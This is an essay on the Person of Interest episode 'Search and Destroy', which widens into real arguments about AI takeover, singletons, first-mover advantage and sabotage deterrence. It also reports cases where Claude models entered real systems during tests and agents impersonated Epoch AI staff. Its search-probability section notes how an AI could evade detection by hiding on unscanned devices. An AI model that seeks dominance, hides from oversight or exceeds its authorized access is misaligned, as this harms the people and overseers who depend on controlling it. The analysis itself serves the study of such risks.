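# "Search and Destroy" (Person of Interest, 2015): Samaritan's hunt for a rival AI

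## The two AIs and what happens in the episode

"Search and Destroy" is the nineteenth episode of the fourth season of *Person of Interest*, an American television drama about two superintelligent computer systems, the Machine and Samaritan, and the people who work for them. A superintelligence outthinks the most able humans in practically every field. Zak Schwartz wrote the episode, Stephen Surjik directed it, and CBS first broadcast it on April 7, 2015. In this episode, Samaritan secretly uses a company's antivirus software to search the world's computers for the Machine, and it ruins the company's founder and chief executive, Sulaiman Khan. The search fails, and Khan dies.

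Khan's company, Castellum, makes antivirus software and has no AI of its own, so the only rival Samaritan is hunting is the Machine. The title is a military term for sending troops to find and kill an enemy. It fits both strands of the story, as the fan-edited Person of Interest Wiki's *Search and Destroy* points out, though Samaritan searches for one target, the Machine, and destroys another, Khan.

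### The Machine and the Numbers

Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire programmer, built the Machine for the US government to predict terrorist attacks from surveillance data. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, the Machine tracks people through existing phone networks, GPS satellites and surveillance cameras. Late in the third season, Finch testifies that it had stopped 54 attacks and saved an estimated 4,000 lives by the time the government received it.

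A system with that much data also picks up signs of murders unrelated to terrorism. The government acts only on the terrorist cases, which it calls "relevant", and ignores the rest as "irrelevant". Finch takes on the irrelevant cases. For each one, the Machine gives him a Number, the social security number of someone it predicts will be part of a violent crime, and he has to work out whether that person is the victim or the perpetrator.

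Finch pays for the work and does the research. John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former spy, follows people and shoots at them when necessary. Detective Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman) helps from inside the New York police. Root (Amy Acker), a hacker and former contract killer, communicates directly with the Machine and often tells the others little about its instructions to her.

### Samaritan and the false identities

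Samaritan has few of the limits that Finch built into the Machine. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm led by the former British agent John Greer (John Nolan), brings it fully online in the season 3 finale, after gaining access to the surveillance feeds of the US National Security Agency. Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina* records that Samaritan first asks Greer, "What are your commands?" Greer replies that it is the other way around, and asks what Samaritan's commands are for him and his people. From then on, he treats Samaritan as his superior.

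Finch's team cannot prevent the launch, but Root and her teammate Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) install seven servers that make Samaritan ignore seven invented identities. The team then has to live under those identities. "The only way to disappear is to appear," Root explains in the voice-over that closes the season. Reese becomes a homicide detective, and the group works out of an abandoned subway station. The identities protect them only as long as nothing they do reveals who they really are, which is why Finch is so reluctant, in "Search and Destroy", to take on a case in which Samaritan is the attacker.

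By then the two systems are openly at war. Earlier in season 4 they talk through human stand-ins, Root for the Machine and a young boy for Samaritan. They disagree about whether humanity needs free will or firm guidance, and by the end it is clear that Samaritan will try to destroy the Machine. Greer is also holding Shaw prisoner, after Decima operative Martine Rousseau (Cara Buono) shot her during a raid on the stock exchange. Mark Oshiro wrote in *Mark Watches 'Person of Interest'* that because Shaw refuses to betray the team, it makes sense for Greer to put his effort into finding the Machine instead.

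### How Samaritan ruins Sulaiman Khan

The plot begins when Samaritan takes over Castellum's antivirus program, though the episode reveals this only late on. Samaritan makes the program search for the Machine's code instead of viruses. The program is on 86% of networked devices, according to SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* (2015), a fan-site review. The operation leaves traces on the company's books, which Khan (Aasif Mandvi) has noticed. Castellum's headquarters draws more power than its servers should need, and company money has been spent on large amounts of diesel fuel although Castellum does not use a generator.

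Khan's secretary then wakes him with the news that someone has hacked the company and published his private emails and details of his personal life. According to Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2015), the leak reveals that he bad-mouthed a friend in an email, has bipolar disorder, and kept risqué photographs of his wife and lied about it. (In Person of Interest Wiki's *Search and Destroy*, the photographs come from an affair of hers.) Alongside these real secrets, the leak includes false evidence that Khan embezzled from his own company. Oshiro argues persuasively that although the emails prove nothing about embezzlement, people whom Khan has just hurt or embarrassed are more willing to believe he is a thief.

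A payphone rings with Khan's Number while Reese is trying to teach Finch to handle a gun. Finch sees that the hacker is exceptional, since even the Machine cannot get through Khan's firewall, but at first he takes Khan for a likely perpetrator, an unstable man with a grievance. Reese sends Zoe Morgan (Paige Turco), a fixer, into the board meeting. The chief accountant confronts Khan there, Khan denies everything, and the directors vote unanimously to fire him. Morgan notices that the hacker has left out Castellum's 2008 accounting scandal, which means the target was Khan and not the company.

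Khan's assistant, one of the few people still loyal to him, brings him a pistol. He goes to a bar to meet a friend, Mark (Stephen Park), and asks him to get into the company's servers and look at the power meters. Khan tells him about the fuel and says that an artificial intelligence is probably targeting him. Mark walks out, but Khan has grabbed his arm during the argument and stolen his employee ID. According to the wiki, this conversation alerts Finch to Samaritan; other summaries say the team works it out because the leak was too fast for a human hacker. Finch wants to stop there, telling Reese, "There is no way to keep the victim safe if the perpetrator is ..." but Reese carries on.

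Khan uses the stolen ID to reach the meters, and the police arrest him in the building. Twenty minutes later he is on his way to Rikers Island, New York's main jail complex. Fusco asks for Khan's release, but a guard finds a series of old felony charges pending against him. Samaritan then pays an inmate $50,000 to kill Khan. Reese, in disguise, stops the inmate and breaks Khan out. Samaritan tracks their car and blocks the road with a row of automatic bollards, posts that rise out of the pavement. The car flips, and Root reaches the wreck before Decima's agents do.

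Samaritan's reason for wanting Khan dead is less obvious than its method. SpoilerTV called Khan the architect of his own death because he could not stop asking questions. That explains the end of the episode better than the beginning, since Samaritan publishes his secrets before he asks most of his questions on screen. The wiki's overview says Samaritan ruins him to get at his software, but the software is already running. Both explanations are probably half right, because a founder who checks his own company's power use was the person most likely to discover the search, and firing him kept him away from the meters.

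### The site in the forest and Khan's death

Khan wakes in a safe house, where his rescuers have tied him up. Finch questions him and reveals as little as he can, though Khan has already guessed most of it. Root is less careful, and the A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* quotes her suggestion for blowing Khan's mind, "Tell him there are two of these things." Khan tells them about the power and the diesel, and Root traces the company's data transmissions to what looks like undeveloped forest.

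They go there in the morning. Reese takes out two cameras, and Root finds a trapdoor in the snow. A Decima technician is minding a surveillance system below it, and Khan panics when he recognizes his own program running on it. Martine and a group of agents ambush them outside. Root and Martine run out of bullets and fight hand to hand. Root has nearly strangled Martine when Reese makes Root retreat.

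The team loses Khan during this fight, but accounts differ on how. The A.V. Club says he is kidnapped after the gunfight. Viewers in the SFF Chronicles forum thread *4:19 Search and Destroy* complained that the team let him walk off in the middle of it, and a reader of Doux Reviews wondered how he got away in five seconds through a sparse, open wood. Both versions can be true if he leaves on his own and Decima then captures him. Oshiro partly blames Finch, arguing that Khan was frustrated at being kept at arm's length and might have stayed if Finch had told him everything in the safe house.

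Back in the city, Finch explains to Reese that the Machine's code is unlike any other. Samaritan has no direct way to trace it, so it took over a program that already looks inside most of the world's devices. The scan has found nothing, and Samaritan concludes, in the words of the wiki's overview, that the Machine is "not on a network enabled device on Earth". io9's *Person Of Interest Shows What Happens When You Look A God In The Eye* took the episode as a sign that Samaritan was nervous and making mistakes. Oshiro was gloomier and thought Greer had now narrowed down where to look. In the season finale, the Machine turns out to be in the power grid, spread across boxes on utility poles. Samaritan learns its location from the Machine itself, not from the scan. Two episodes after "Search and Destroy", the Machine reveals where it is in exchange for the lives of Finch and Root.

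Meanwhile, Khan is at Samaritan's base, demanding to know why this has happened to him. Greer confirms that both systems exist and asks whether he is satisfied. Khan asks to look Samaritan in the eyes. Greer shoots him, and he dies facing Samaritan's emblem on a computer screen.

### Root's briefcase

Root spends much of the episode on a separate errand. She knocks out everyone in a restaurant with gas and takes a briefcase that had belonged to two mercenaries. Armed men come after her. According to the wiki, they are the Russian mercenaries, following a tracker in the case; other summaries describe them as Decima agents. At the end the Machine sends her a code, 314, the first three digits of pi. The case contains a Fabergé egg, which she smashes. She keeps the case, which is nearly indestructible and has already shielded her from gunfire.

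Most reviewers were baffled by this. One reader in the comments at SpoilerTV guessed that the case would carry some version of the Machine's code, perhaps with the help of an algorithm by Caleb Phipps, a young programmer from earlier episodes. The guess was nearly right. In the season finale, Samaritan uses power surges to destroy the boxes on the grid, and the team copies the Machine's core code onto memory chips in a briefcase, using Phipps's algorithm to compress it. Person of Interest Wiki's *YHWH* lists 70 chips of 128 gigabytes each, just under nine terabytes before compression. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections*, the series' creator Jonathan Nolan compared the contents to a strand of DNA, from which the characters would have to grow the Machine again. The wiki's entry on the finale does not say that this is the briefcase Root stole, but it probably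 is, since the theft has no other obvious purpose.

### What Samaritan does through machines and what it needs people for

Samaritan can do a great deal to Khan without a body. It breaks into his company, publishes his emails, plants evidence of embezzlement, follows him on cameras, pays his would-be killer and uses bollards to close a road in front of his car. The bollards are the only part of this that touches him physically, and he survives.

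The rest depends on what people decide to do. Directors fire Khan, friends drop him, police officers arrest him and guards lock him up, roughly as they would if the records were true. None of them knows that Samaritan exists. The inmate at Rikers knows he is being paid to commit a murder, but presumably not who is paying him. Only Decima's staff know what they are working for. Samaritan needs them to look after the underground site, fight off intruders, and capture and kill Khan, because forged records can't do those jobs.

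io9 noticed that Samaritan seems to prefer the indirect way even when it is the worse one. Martine is impatient for a bigger part, and she would presumably have shot Khan in an afternoon. Samaritan handles him itself, through the leak, the frame-up and the jail, and io9 called the result "baroque". It also backfires, since Khan survives long enough to lead the team to the hidden site. Martine has to make do with Root, whom Greer gives her permission to kill.

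Some viewers on the SFF Chronicles forum thought the part of the plan involving people made no more sense. One asked why Samaritan did not buy Castellum, as it had bought other companies. Another had expected Greer to recruit Khan, whose skill with scanning software was clearly useful, and saw no point in bringing him to the base only to execute him. The plot does not adequately explain either choice. Samaritan's display labels Khan an active threat to "eliminate", so the decision to kill him was clearly Samaritan's.

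## Why one AI would hunt another, and whether being first decides the contest

In January 2015, three months before "Search and Destroy", io9's *Forget Skynet* asked the makers of *Person of Interest* whether Samaritan or the Machine could stop people from building more AIs. Jonathan Nolan said Samaritan might be very interested in strangling its rivals "in the cradle", or in cultivating them. The series uses both ideas. Samaritan tries to win the Machine over before deciding to destroy it, and near the end of the final season Greer tells Finch that Samaritan would like the two systems to rule the world together.

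Greg Plageman, who ran the show with Nolan, told io9 that nobody knows whether a real AI would have morals or any sympathy for people, so the writers created one that does and one that may not. In TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Reflect on the Drama's Journey*, Nolan recalled that CBS could accept one invisible, all-knowing character but grew uneasy at a second, and expected the Samaritan story to run its course. A quick win for either side would have ended the show, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the plot as evidence about AI.

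When discussing real AI, Plageman repeatedly talked about the race to build it. He told Maass, in *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, that the nearest precedent was the Manhattan Project, except that Silicon Valley billionaires were now competing alongside governments. In Give Me My Remote's *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 4* (2014), he explained the hurry by saying that whoever gets there first will have something more intelligent than any of us.

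Nolan doubted that AI development would have a single endpoint. In io9's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, an interview from the end of season 3, he predicted a "pantheon" of competing intelligences, because life on Earth branched into many forms and seldom converged. (He cited the Cretaceous period, but probably meant the Cambrian, when most of the major animal groups appear in the fossil record.) The analogy is shaky because evolution has no foresight, while an AI could plan to prevent rivals from emerging. Branching also doesn't guarantee lasting diversity, since only one of several human species survives.

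### Who was first, and who won

The Machine has a head start of about eight years. Flashbacks show it running in 2006, when Finch erases its memory every night because its growing abilities worry him. He built it as a closed system that takes no orders from the government. Samaritan comes fully online in 2014 as an open system that its operators can question and direct, and it takes control almost at once.

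The Machine tries once to stop Samaritan before it is established. Late in season 3, it directs the team to kill a congressman who is about to help Samaritan get the government's surveillance feeds. The team refuses, and Finch never fully regains his faith in the Machine.

By season 4 the Machine is in hiding and Samaritan is trying to draw it out. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War* describes how Samaritan rids New York of crime for a day, partly by executing guilty people without trial, and then causes chaos to show the alternative. When the two AIs talk, Samaritan asks whether the Machine would give its life to save its human agents. Eleven episodes later, the Machine does much the same, revealing its location to save Finch and Root. Threatening people the Machine cares about therefore works better for Samaritan than its antivirus search for the Machine's code, which had already failed.

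The attack on the power grid in "YHWH" then reduces the Machine to what fits in a briefcase. Nolan told TVLine that one question for season 5 was whether it would be the same Machine when the team turned it back on. They rebuild it on 300 stolen PlayStation 3s, and Finch sets a miniature copy of it against a miniature Samaritan on a computer cut off from every network. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine loses more than 10 billion of these fights and wins none. Root wants Finch to rewrite the Machine's code so it can defend itself better. He refuses because he fears any unrestrained superintelligence, even his own. "I'm afraid we're fighting a war we can't win," SpoilerTV quotes him as saying.

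The Machine and its allies still win. Finch steals a computer virus called ICE-9, which destroys both AIs along with much of the world's computing infrastructure, but Samaritan escapes by sending a compressed copy of itself to a satellite. Reese dies uploading a copy of the Machine to the same satellite, and this time the Machine defeats Samaritan.

In an interview for IGN, Fowler and Goldman (2016) asked how the Machine could win after losing so often. Plageman answered that the virus had made it and Samaritan more evenly matched. That can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated fights were also between stripped-down copies, and the Machine lost all of them. Nolan partly credited "all that relentless training", which makes more sense, although the audience never sees the training produce a win.

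The order of arrival decides very little in this story. The Machine is first, but Finch won't let it use its lead, and Samaritan nearly wins despite arriving second because nobody holds it back. To dominate, a first mover has to be willing to stop the next one, and the only time the Machine tries, its own team overrules it. The finale doesn't settle whether the contest is over. Plageman told TVLine (*Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets*, 2016) that the premise left room to come back and see whether another superintelligence had emerged.

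### Why a system would want its rival gone

*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), offers a possible explanation for Samaritan's hostility that would apply to an AI of almost any character. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves from harm, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. The field's stock example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no fear of death, but it can predict that being switched off would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent that.

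A rival superintelligence might shut Samaritan down, tamper with its goals or take over the surveillance feeds it depends on. Those threats alone don't justify a hunt, because a truce might serve Samaritan better than a war. But Samaritan can't verify a truce. Finch could promise that the Machine would never attack, and for most of the series he would mean it, but Samaritan can't inspect the code of a system it can't find. Its suspicion also has some basis, since Finch eventually releases the ICE-9 virus.

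The Machine can give itself up for two people and still fit Omohundro's argument about a drive to survive, because he treats survival mostly as a means to a system's other goals. Protecting those two people is apparently one of the Machine's goals.

Samaritan is trying to become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain. Samaritan has much of that control, but it can't be secure while a hidden system of the same kind is still running, so the Machine matters to it more than any government does. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in its inhabitants' daily lives, which is very close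 to the dystopia Nolan said he was writing.

### How much a head start is worth

Bostrom argued that a singleton could form when someone gets far enough ahead through an AI breakthrough and uses the lead to keep others from catching up. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group post, summarized it as enough of an advantage, technological or otherwise, for complete world domination. By contrast, a first-mover advantage is any benefit from reaching a capability before one's rivals, and it may be small or short-lived.

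Timing largely determines whether the weaker advantage turns into the stronger one. *The Polarity Problem* compares how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power with the lag before the next one appears. If the first gains power quickly enough, it can shut out the second before that AI can defend itself.

Suppose one developer starts advancing from human-level AI towards superintelligence six months before its nearest rival, and both advance at the same steady rate.

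- **The step takes three months.** The leader finishes three months before the rival even starts. It then has six months as the only superintelligence in the world, unless it uses that time to make sure the rival never finishes.
- **The step takes five years.** The leader is a tenth of the way there when the rival starts. When the leader finishes, the rival has covered nine-tenths of the distance, and everyone else has had five years to see what was coming.

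If a step takes time T and the leader starts it L before its rival, the rival has completed 1 − L/T of the step when the leader finishes, provided L is shorter than T. If L is longer, the rival hasn't started.

The assumption of steady progress makes the rival look stronger than it would be under exponential growth. If capability doubles every six months throughout the five years, the rival finishes with half the leader's capability, and if it grows tenfold every six months, with a tenth. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's categories for the speed of the transition: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one can be over in minutes. These categories don't settle whether being first decides the contest either, because three months and five years both count as "moderate".

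In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a leader has a real chance of dominating even when progress is gradual. He started from the researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. At the speeds Christiano predicted, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough. Kokotajlo put the chance of one AI or project getting into that position at 30% or more.

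Kokotajlo argued that a single project could pull ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, as long as it kept its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Suppose the leader makes ten discoveries a month, the runner-up makes nine, and both hide them, while everybody else publishes 80. After a year the leader can use 1,080 discoveries and the runner-up 1,068. The leader is ahead of everyone despite making only about a tenth of the discoveries. But its lead is only about 1%, so the argument depends almost entirely on a further assumption, that discoveries speed up later discoveries and so widen the gap.

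Kokotajlo also miscalculates when he equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, since his own multiplier gives 5 to 50. Six months would therefore reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then. He later came to think that his original argument contained a big mistake. In his revised version, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he still gives the leader a reasonable chance, but he notes that spies, leaks and defections shorten a lead, while a large company can lengthen one by lobbying for rules that hold back its competitors.

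Christiano was more doubtful. He wrote in the reading group that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized than to take everyone else's.

Another reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that smallpox and local allies contributed much to these victories. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions with the AI advising one of them. This is a fair description of Samaritan, which doesn't have to outproduce anyone because Decima and the US government supply people and data.

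### Whether several AIs could keep one another in check

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of a future with many competing AIs. He and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook all the others. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected useful innovations to be numerous, mostly small and hard for one project to monopolize.

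*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* addresses another of Hanson's arguments, that large organizations are already superintelligent compared with any one person, and that competition between them keeps them tolerable. It replies that future AIs will be much further above us than any company is, so we can learn little from our record with companies. It also identifies the possibility of very rapid software improvement as a huge crux, so the disagreement again depends on T. Hanson's view looks much better if the step takes five years than if it takes three months.

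A world of many AIs might be unpleasant for people even if it were stable. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a scenario in which AIs copy themselves until they reach the limits of available energy, then undergo fierce natural selection. Bostrom had a similar worry, and counted the power to prevent arms races and harmful selection among the advantages of a singleton. Greer would agree, since in a flashback to 1973 he predicts that wars between nations will one day be obsolete.

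The drawback of a singleton, for Bostrom, is that a bad one would harm the whole world at once. Today a badly run country can fall behind its neighbors, lose people to them or learn from them, but none of this can happen when one ruler governs the world. He still thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually.

Omohundro hoped for many AIs, even though his argument makes rival AIs sound dangerous. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, he proposed a society of AIs and humans under a shared constitution, in which the AIs would police one another because people would be too slow to do it. *Person of Interest* has too few AIs to test this, since it takes at least three for the weaker ones to combine against the strongest. The Machine's only allies are a handful of people in a subway station.

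### Why governments might attack first

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect states to do the hunting, before the rival system is finished. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else.

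The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as bribing or blackmailing insiders or quietly corrupting a training run. It would then turn to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply and, as a last resort, missiles. If every state expects this, none should dare to race for superintelligence.

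Automated AI research makes it tempting to race. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years at the old pace. They think the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to get it. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

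MAIM depends on finding the target. Large data centers are visible to satellites, and burying one could make construction take three to five times as long. Samaritan can destroy almost anything it finds, but the Machine has spread itself through the power grid, leaving no obvious target. Real AI projects that need enormous data centers are much closer to the paper's scenario than to the show's, though this could change if training needed less hardware in one place.

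The nearest thing to MAIM in the series is ICE-9, which cripples both sides. It doesn't deter Samaritan, because a deterrent has to be known in advance and Finch spends years refusing to consider anything like it. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want each power's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and inspections so that states don't have to guess what their rivals are building.

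Speed is also a problem for this plan. A state has a fair chance of noticing a five-year climb and deciding how to respond, but a three-month climb may be over before its spies have reported. A government that expects this has a reason to strike early, on worse information.

Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary halt, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo later founded, is more hopeful about slowing down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on the nonprofit's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. If such a delay made progress toward superintelligence itself more gradual, a six-month lead would be worth less, and so would an attack on whoever held it.

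## The episode's methods compared with real software, leaks and data centers

A state can look for a rival's data center in satellite photographs, but Samaritan has to search for the Machine through other people's antivirus software. Two and a half years after the episode aired, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used a real antivirus program in much the same way.

### Turning antivirus software into a search tool

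An antivirus program needs access to everything on a computer, since a virus could be anywhere. It compares each file with a list of signatures, patterns of code found in known malicious software. The company that makes the program sends new signatures over the internet, and customers almost never look at them. When a file matches, the program removes or disables it and reports the match to the company.

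The same scan works for patterns that don't come from a virus. If whoever controls the updates adds a signature for the words "top secret", the program looks for documents containing those words, and its reports show which computers hold them. Samaritan uses this method to search for the Machine's code. In Person of Interest Wiki's summary, Finch observes that Samaritan has "re-tasked" Khan's software, which is accurate because the scanner itself barely has to change.

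The fullest account of the Russian case is *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a New York Times story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News. About 400 million people and some two dozen US government agencies used software from the Russian company Kaspersky Lab. According to the story, Russian government hackers used the software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programs. They obtained classified documents that a National Security Agency (NSA) employee had improperly stored on a home computer.

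The United States learned of the search from Israeli intelligence, which had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014 and watched the Russians conduct it. Kaspersky didn't discover the intrusion until mid-2015, so the Israelis were probably still in the network when CBS broadcast "Search and Destroy" that April.

The evidence is secret and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Kaspersky denied knowing about the operation and said it had never helped a government with espionage. Ynetnews' *Israeli spies found Russians using popular software for hacks* relays a report that US intelligence thought Russia's FSB security service had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code. Such access would not prove that the company cooperated. Experts told the Times that Russian spies could in theory have exploited the software without Kaspersky's knowledge, which is Khan's situation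 in the episode.

Later that October, Kaspersky acknowledged that its software had copied the source code of an American hacking tool from a computer in the United States. It said the scanner had flagged the tool as malware and that its chief executive had ordered the copy destroyed. Fortune (2017) called the explanation plausible but expected US officials to see it as confirming their fears. The events fit both readings, because a scanner used for spying would also match files and report them.

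The US government did not rely on Kaspersky's word. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to remove the company's products, and that December Congress banned government use by law. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned sales to all American customers and set a deadline for the company to stop sending updates to existing ones. The ban on updates made sense because a new list of signatures can turn a harmless scanner into a search tool.

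A month later, on July 19, 2024, the American security firm CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed the computers that installed it. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* describes it as a content update that included malware signatures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already reached 8.5 million devices. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put that at less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was far out of proportion to that share because so many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. Doan and Day (2024) titled their article on the outage *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*.

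CrowdStrike's mistake was obvious because it crashed millions of computers, while a subtle change to antivirus signatures might go unnoticed for years. But no real antivirus product comes close to being on 86% of networked devices, as Castellum supposedly is.

### Why Samaritan doesn't write its own program

In the forum thread *4:19 Search and Destroy*, one viewer asked how a human could design software that an AI couldn't. Another replied that neither AI was built to write software, which was a more reasonable guess in 2015 than it is now. A third argued, more plausibly, that taking over an existing program is more efficient than learning to do the same job independently.

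Samaritan could surely write a better scanner than Khan's, but it would then have to get it onto billions of computers, past the antivirus software already there, without alerting the Machine. Castellum's customers have already installed its program, given it access to their files and agreed to accept its updates. The Russian hackers had the same reason to use Kaspersky. They could presumably write a program that looks for code names, but they couldn't persuade American officials to install it.

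Samaritan seems to have valued Castellum for some time. According to Person of Interest Wiki, most of Khan's investments lose heavily in a stock market crash earlier in the season, but Castellum doesn't, apparently because Samaritan protected it. A failing antivirus company would lose customers, and with them the devices Samaritan wanted to search.

To take over such a company, an AI would probably have to break into its network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests they had been told were simulations. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide the behavior.

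A milder incident in October involved Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that agents in another organization's evaluation probed the group's website and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data.

### What an empty search proves

Samaritan's scan finds nothing, so Samaritan concludes that the Machine is not on any networked device. Suppose Samaritan was 90% sure before the scan that the Machine was on one, with every device equally likely, and that Castellum's scanner covers 86% of devices and always detects the Machine on a device it covers.

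Out of 1,000 such cases, the Machine is on a networked device in 900 and somewhere else in 100. The scan finds it in 774 of the 900 and misses it in the other 126, because it is on a device without Castellum's software. If the scan finds nothing, 226 cases remain, and the Machine is on a networked device in 126 of them, or about 56%. In general, if p is the starting probability that the Machine is on a networked device and c is the share of those devices covered, the probability after an empty search is p(1 − c)/(1 − pc).

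Samaritan should therefore still think it slightly more likely than not that the Machine is on a networked device. An empty search would lower that probability to 5% only if Castellum covered about 99.4% of devices. If it covered 1%, roughly the share of Windows machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed, an empty search would lower the probability only from 90% to 89.9%.

The calculation understates the power of Samaritan's search because it assumes the Machine sits on a single device. If the Machine had parts on three devices chosen at random, all three would have to escape the scan, and the 56% would fall to about 2%. The scan would almost certainly find some part of a system spread over thousands of devices.

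But the Machine doesn't choose its hiding places at random. If it can tell which devices run Castellum's software, it can avoid them all, and an empty search would leave the probability at 90%. One viewer on the forum pointed out that all kinds of gadgets connect to the internet, such as the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists. Antivirus companies mostly ignore devices like these, so a careful AI would hide in the missing 14%.

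The scanner's apparent accuracy is also doubtful. A signature scan needs a known pattern, and Samaritan has apparently never had a copy of the Machine's code. The Russian hackers had an easier job because they could search for actual code names. Samaritan may instead be looking for any code unlike everything else, but a lot of code is unusual. If Castellum covered 8.6 billion devices and only one in a million set off a false alarm, Samaritan would have 8,600 false leads. The episode shows no false alarms, which is harder to believe than the failure to find the Machine.

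"YHWH" places the Machine in boxes on the power grid. The boxes must be connected to something, because the Machine can still ring payphones, so Samaritan's conclusion is probably false if taken literally. In practice, Samaritan was right to give up on Castellum, because equipment on utility poles doesn't run antivirus software.

### Publishing a person's secrets

The leak that ruins Khan has a precedent in the November 2014 attack on the film studio Sony Pictures. Hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace crippled the studio's computer network and published unreleased films, employees' Social Security numbers and executives' private emails. They also demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the leader of North Korea. The FBI blamed the North Korean government, which denied involvement.

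Doux Reviews suspected that "Search and Destroy" began as a "ripped from the headlines" version of the Sony hack. The timing fits, since the episode aired less than five months after the hack.

The best-known casualty was Amy Pascal, the studio's co-chair. In genuine emails exposed by the leak, she and a producer had joked about which films President Obama might like, most of them with black casts. She apologized, and in February 2015 Sony announced that she would step down. Doux Reviews noted a similar pattern in the episode, where almost everyone abandons Khan over things he has really done, even though Samaritan also frames him for embezzlement.

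An executive can lose his friends and perhaps his position over an embarrassing email, but the email can't put him on Rikers Island. For that, Samaritan has to plant forged felony charges in official records, which the Sony hackers never attempted. Samaritan is also more selective. The hackers released personal data in bulk, which hurt thousands of ordinary employees as well as the executives. Samaritan leaves out Castellum's old accounting scandal and limits the damage to one man because it still needs the company to stay in business.

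The most effective part of the leak may be the revelation that Khan has bipolar disorder, because it makes his correct suspicion that an artificial intelligence is after him sound like a symptom. Even Finch, who knows that such systems exist, is wary of him at first. The A.V. Club saw some commentary here on bias against people with mental illness and wished the episode had explored Khan's character further.

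Khan could in theory have disproved the embezzlement accusation, but he couldn't have made people forget the emails. Nine days after the episode aired, WikiLeaks published more than 170,000 of Sony's emails in an archive that anyone could search by name.

### Finding hidden computers by their electricity

Khan's evidence comes from power meters and fuel purchases. Samaritan's need for energy recurs in the series, and Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) recalls a plot in which Samaritan steals generators on a large scale. Khan's reasoning is sound, because an intruder can falsify a computer's logs but can't run its processors without electricity.

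Researchers are interested in the same clue because a treaty limiting AI development would need a way to find undeclared data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate that 100,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power) draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) write that sites larger than that are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100s.

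Below that size, the job quickly becomes much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how a site of each size would look from outside.

| Size in H100s | Steady power draw | Other users with a similar draw | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
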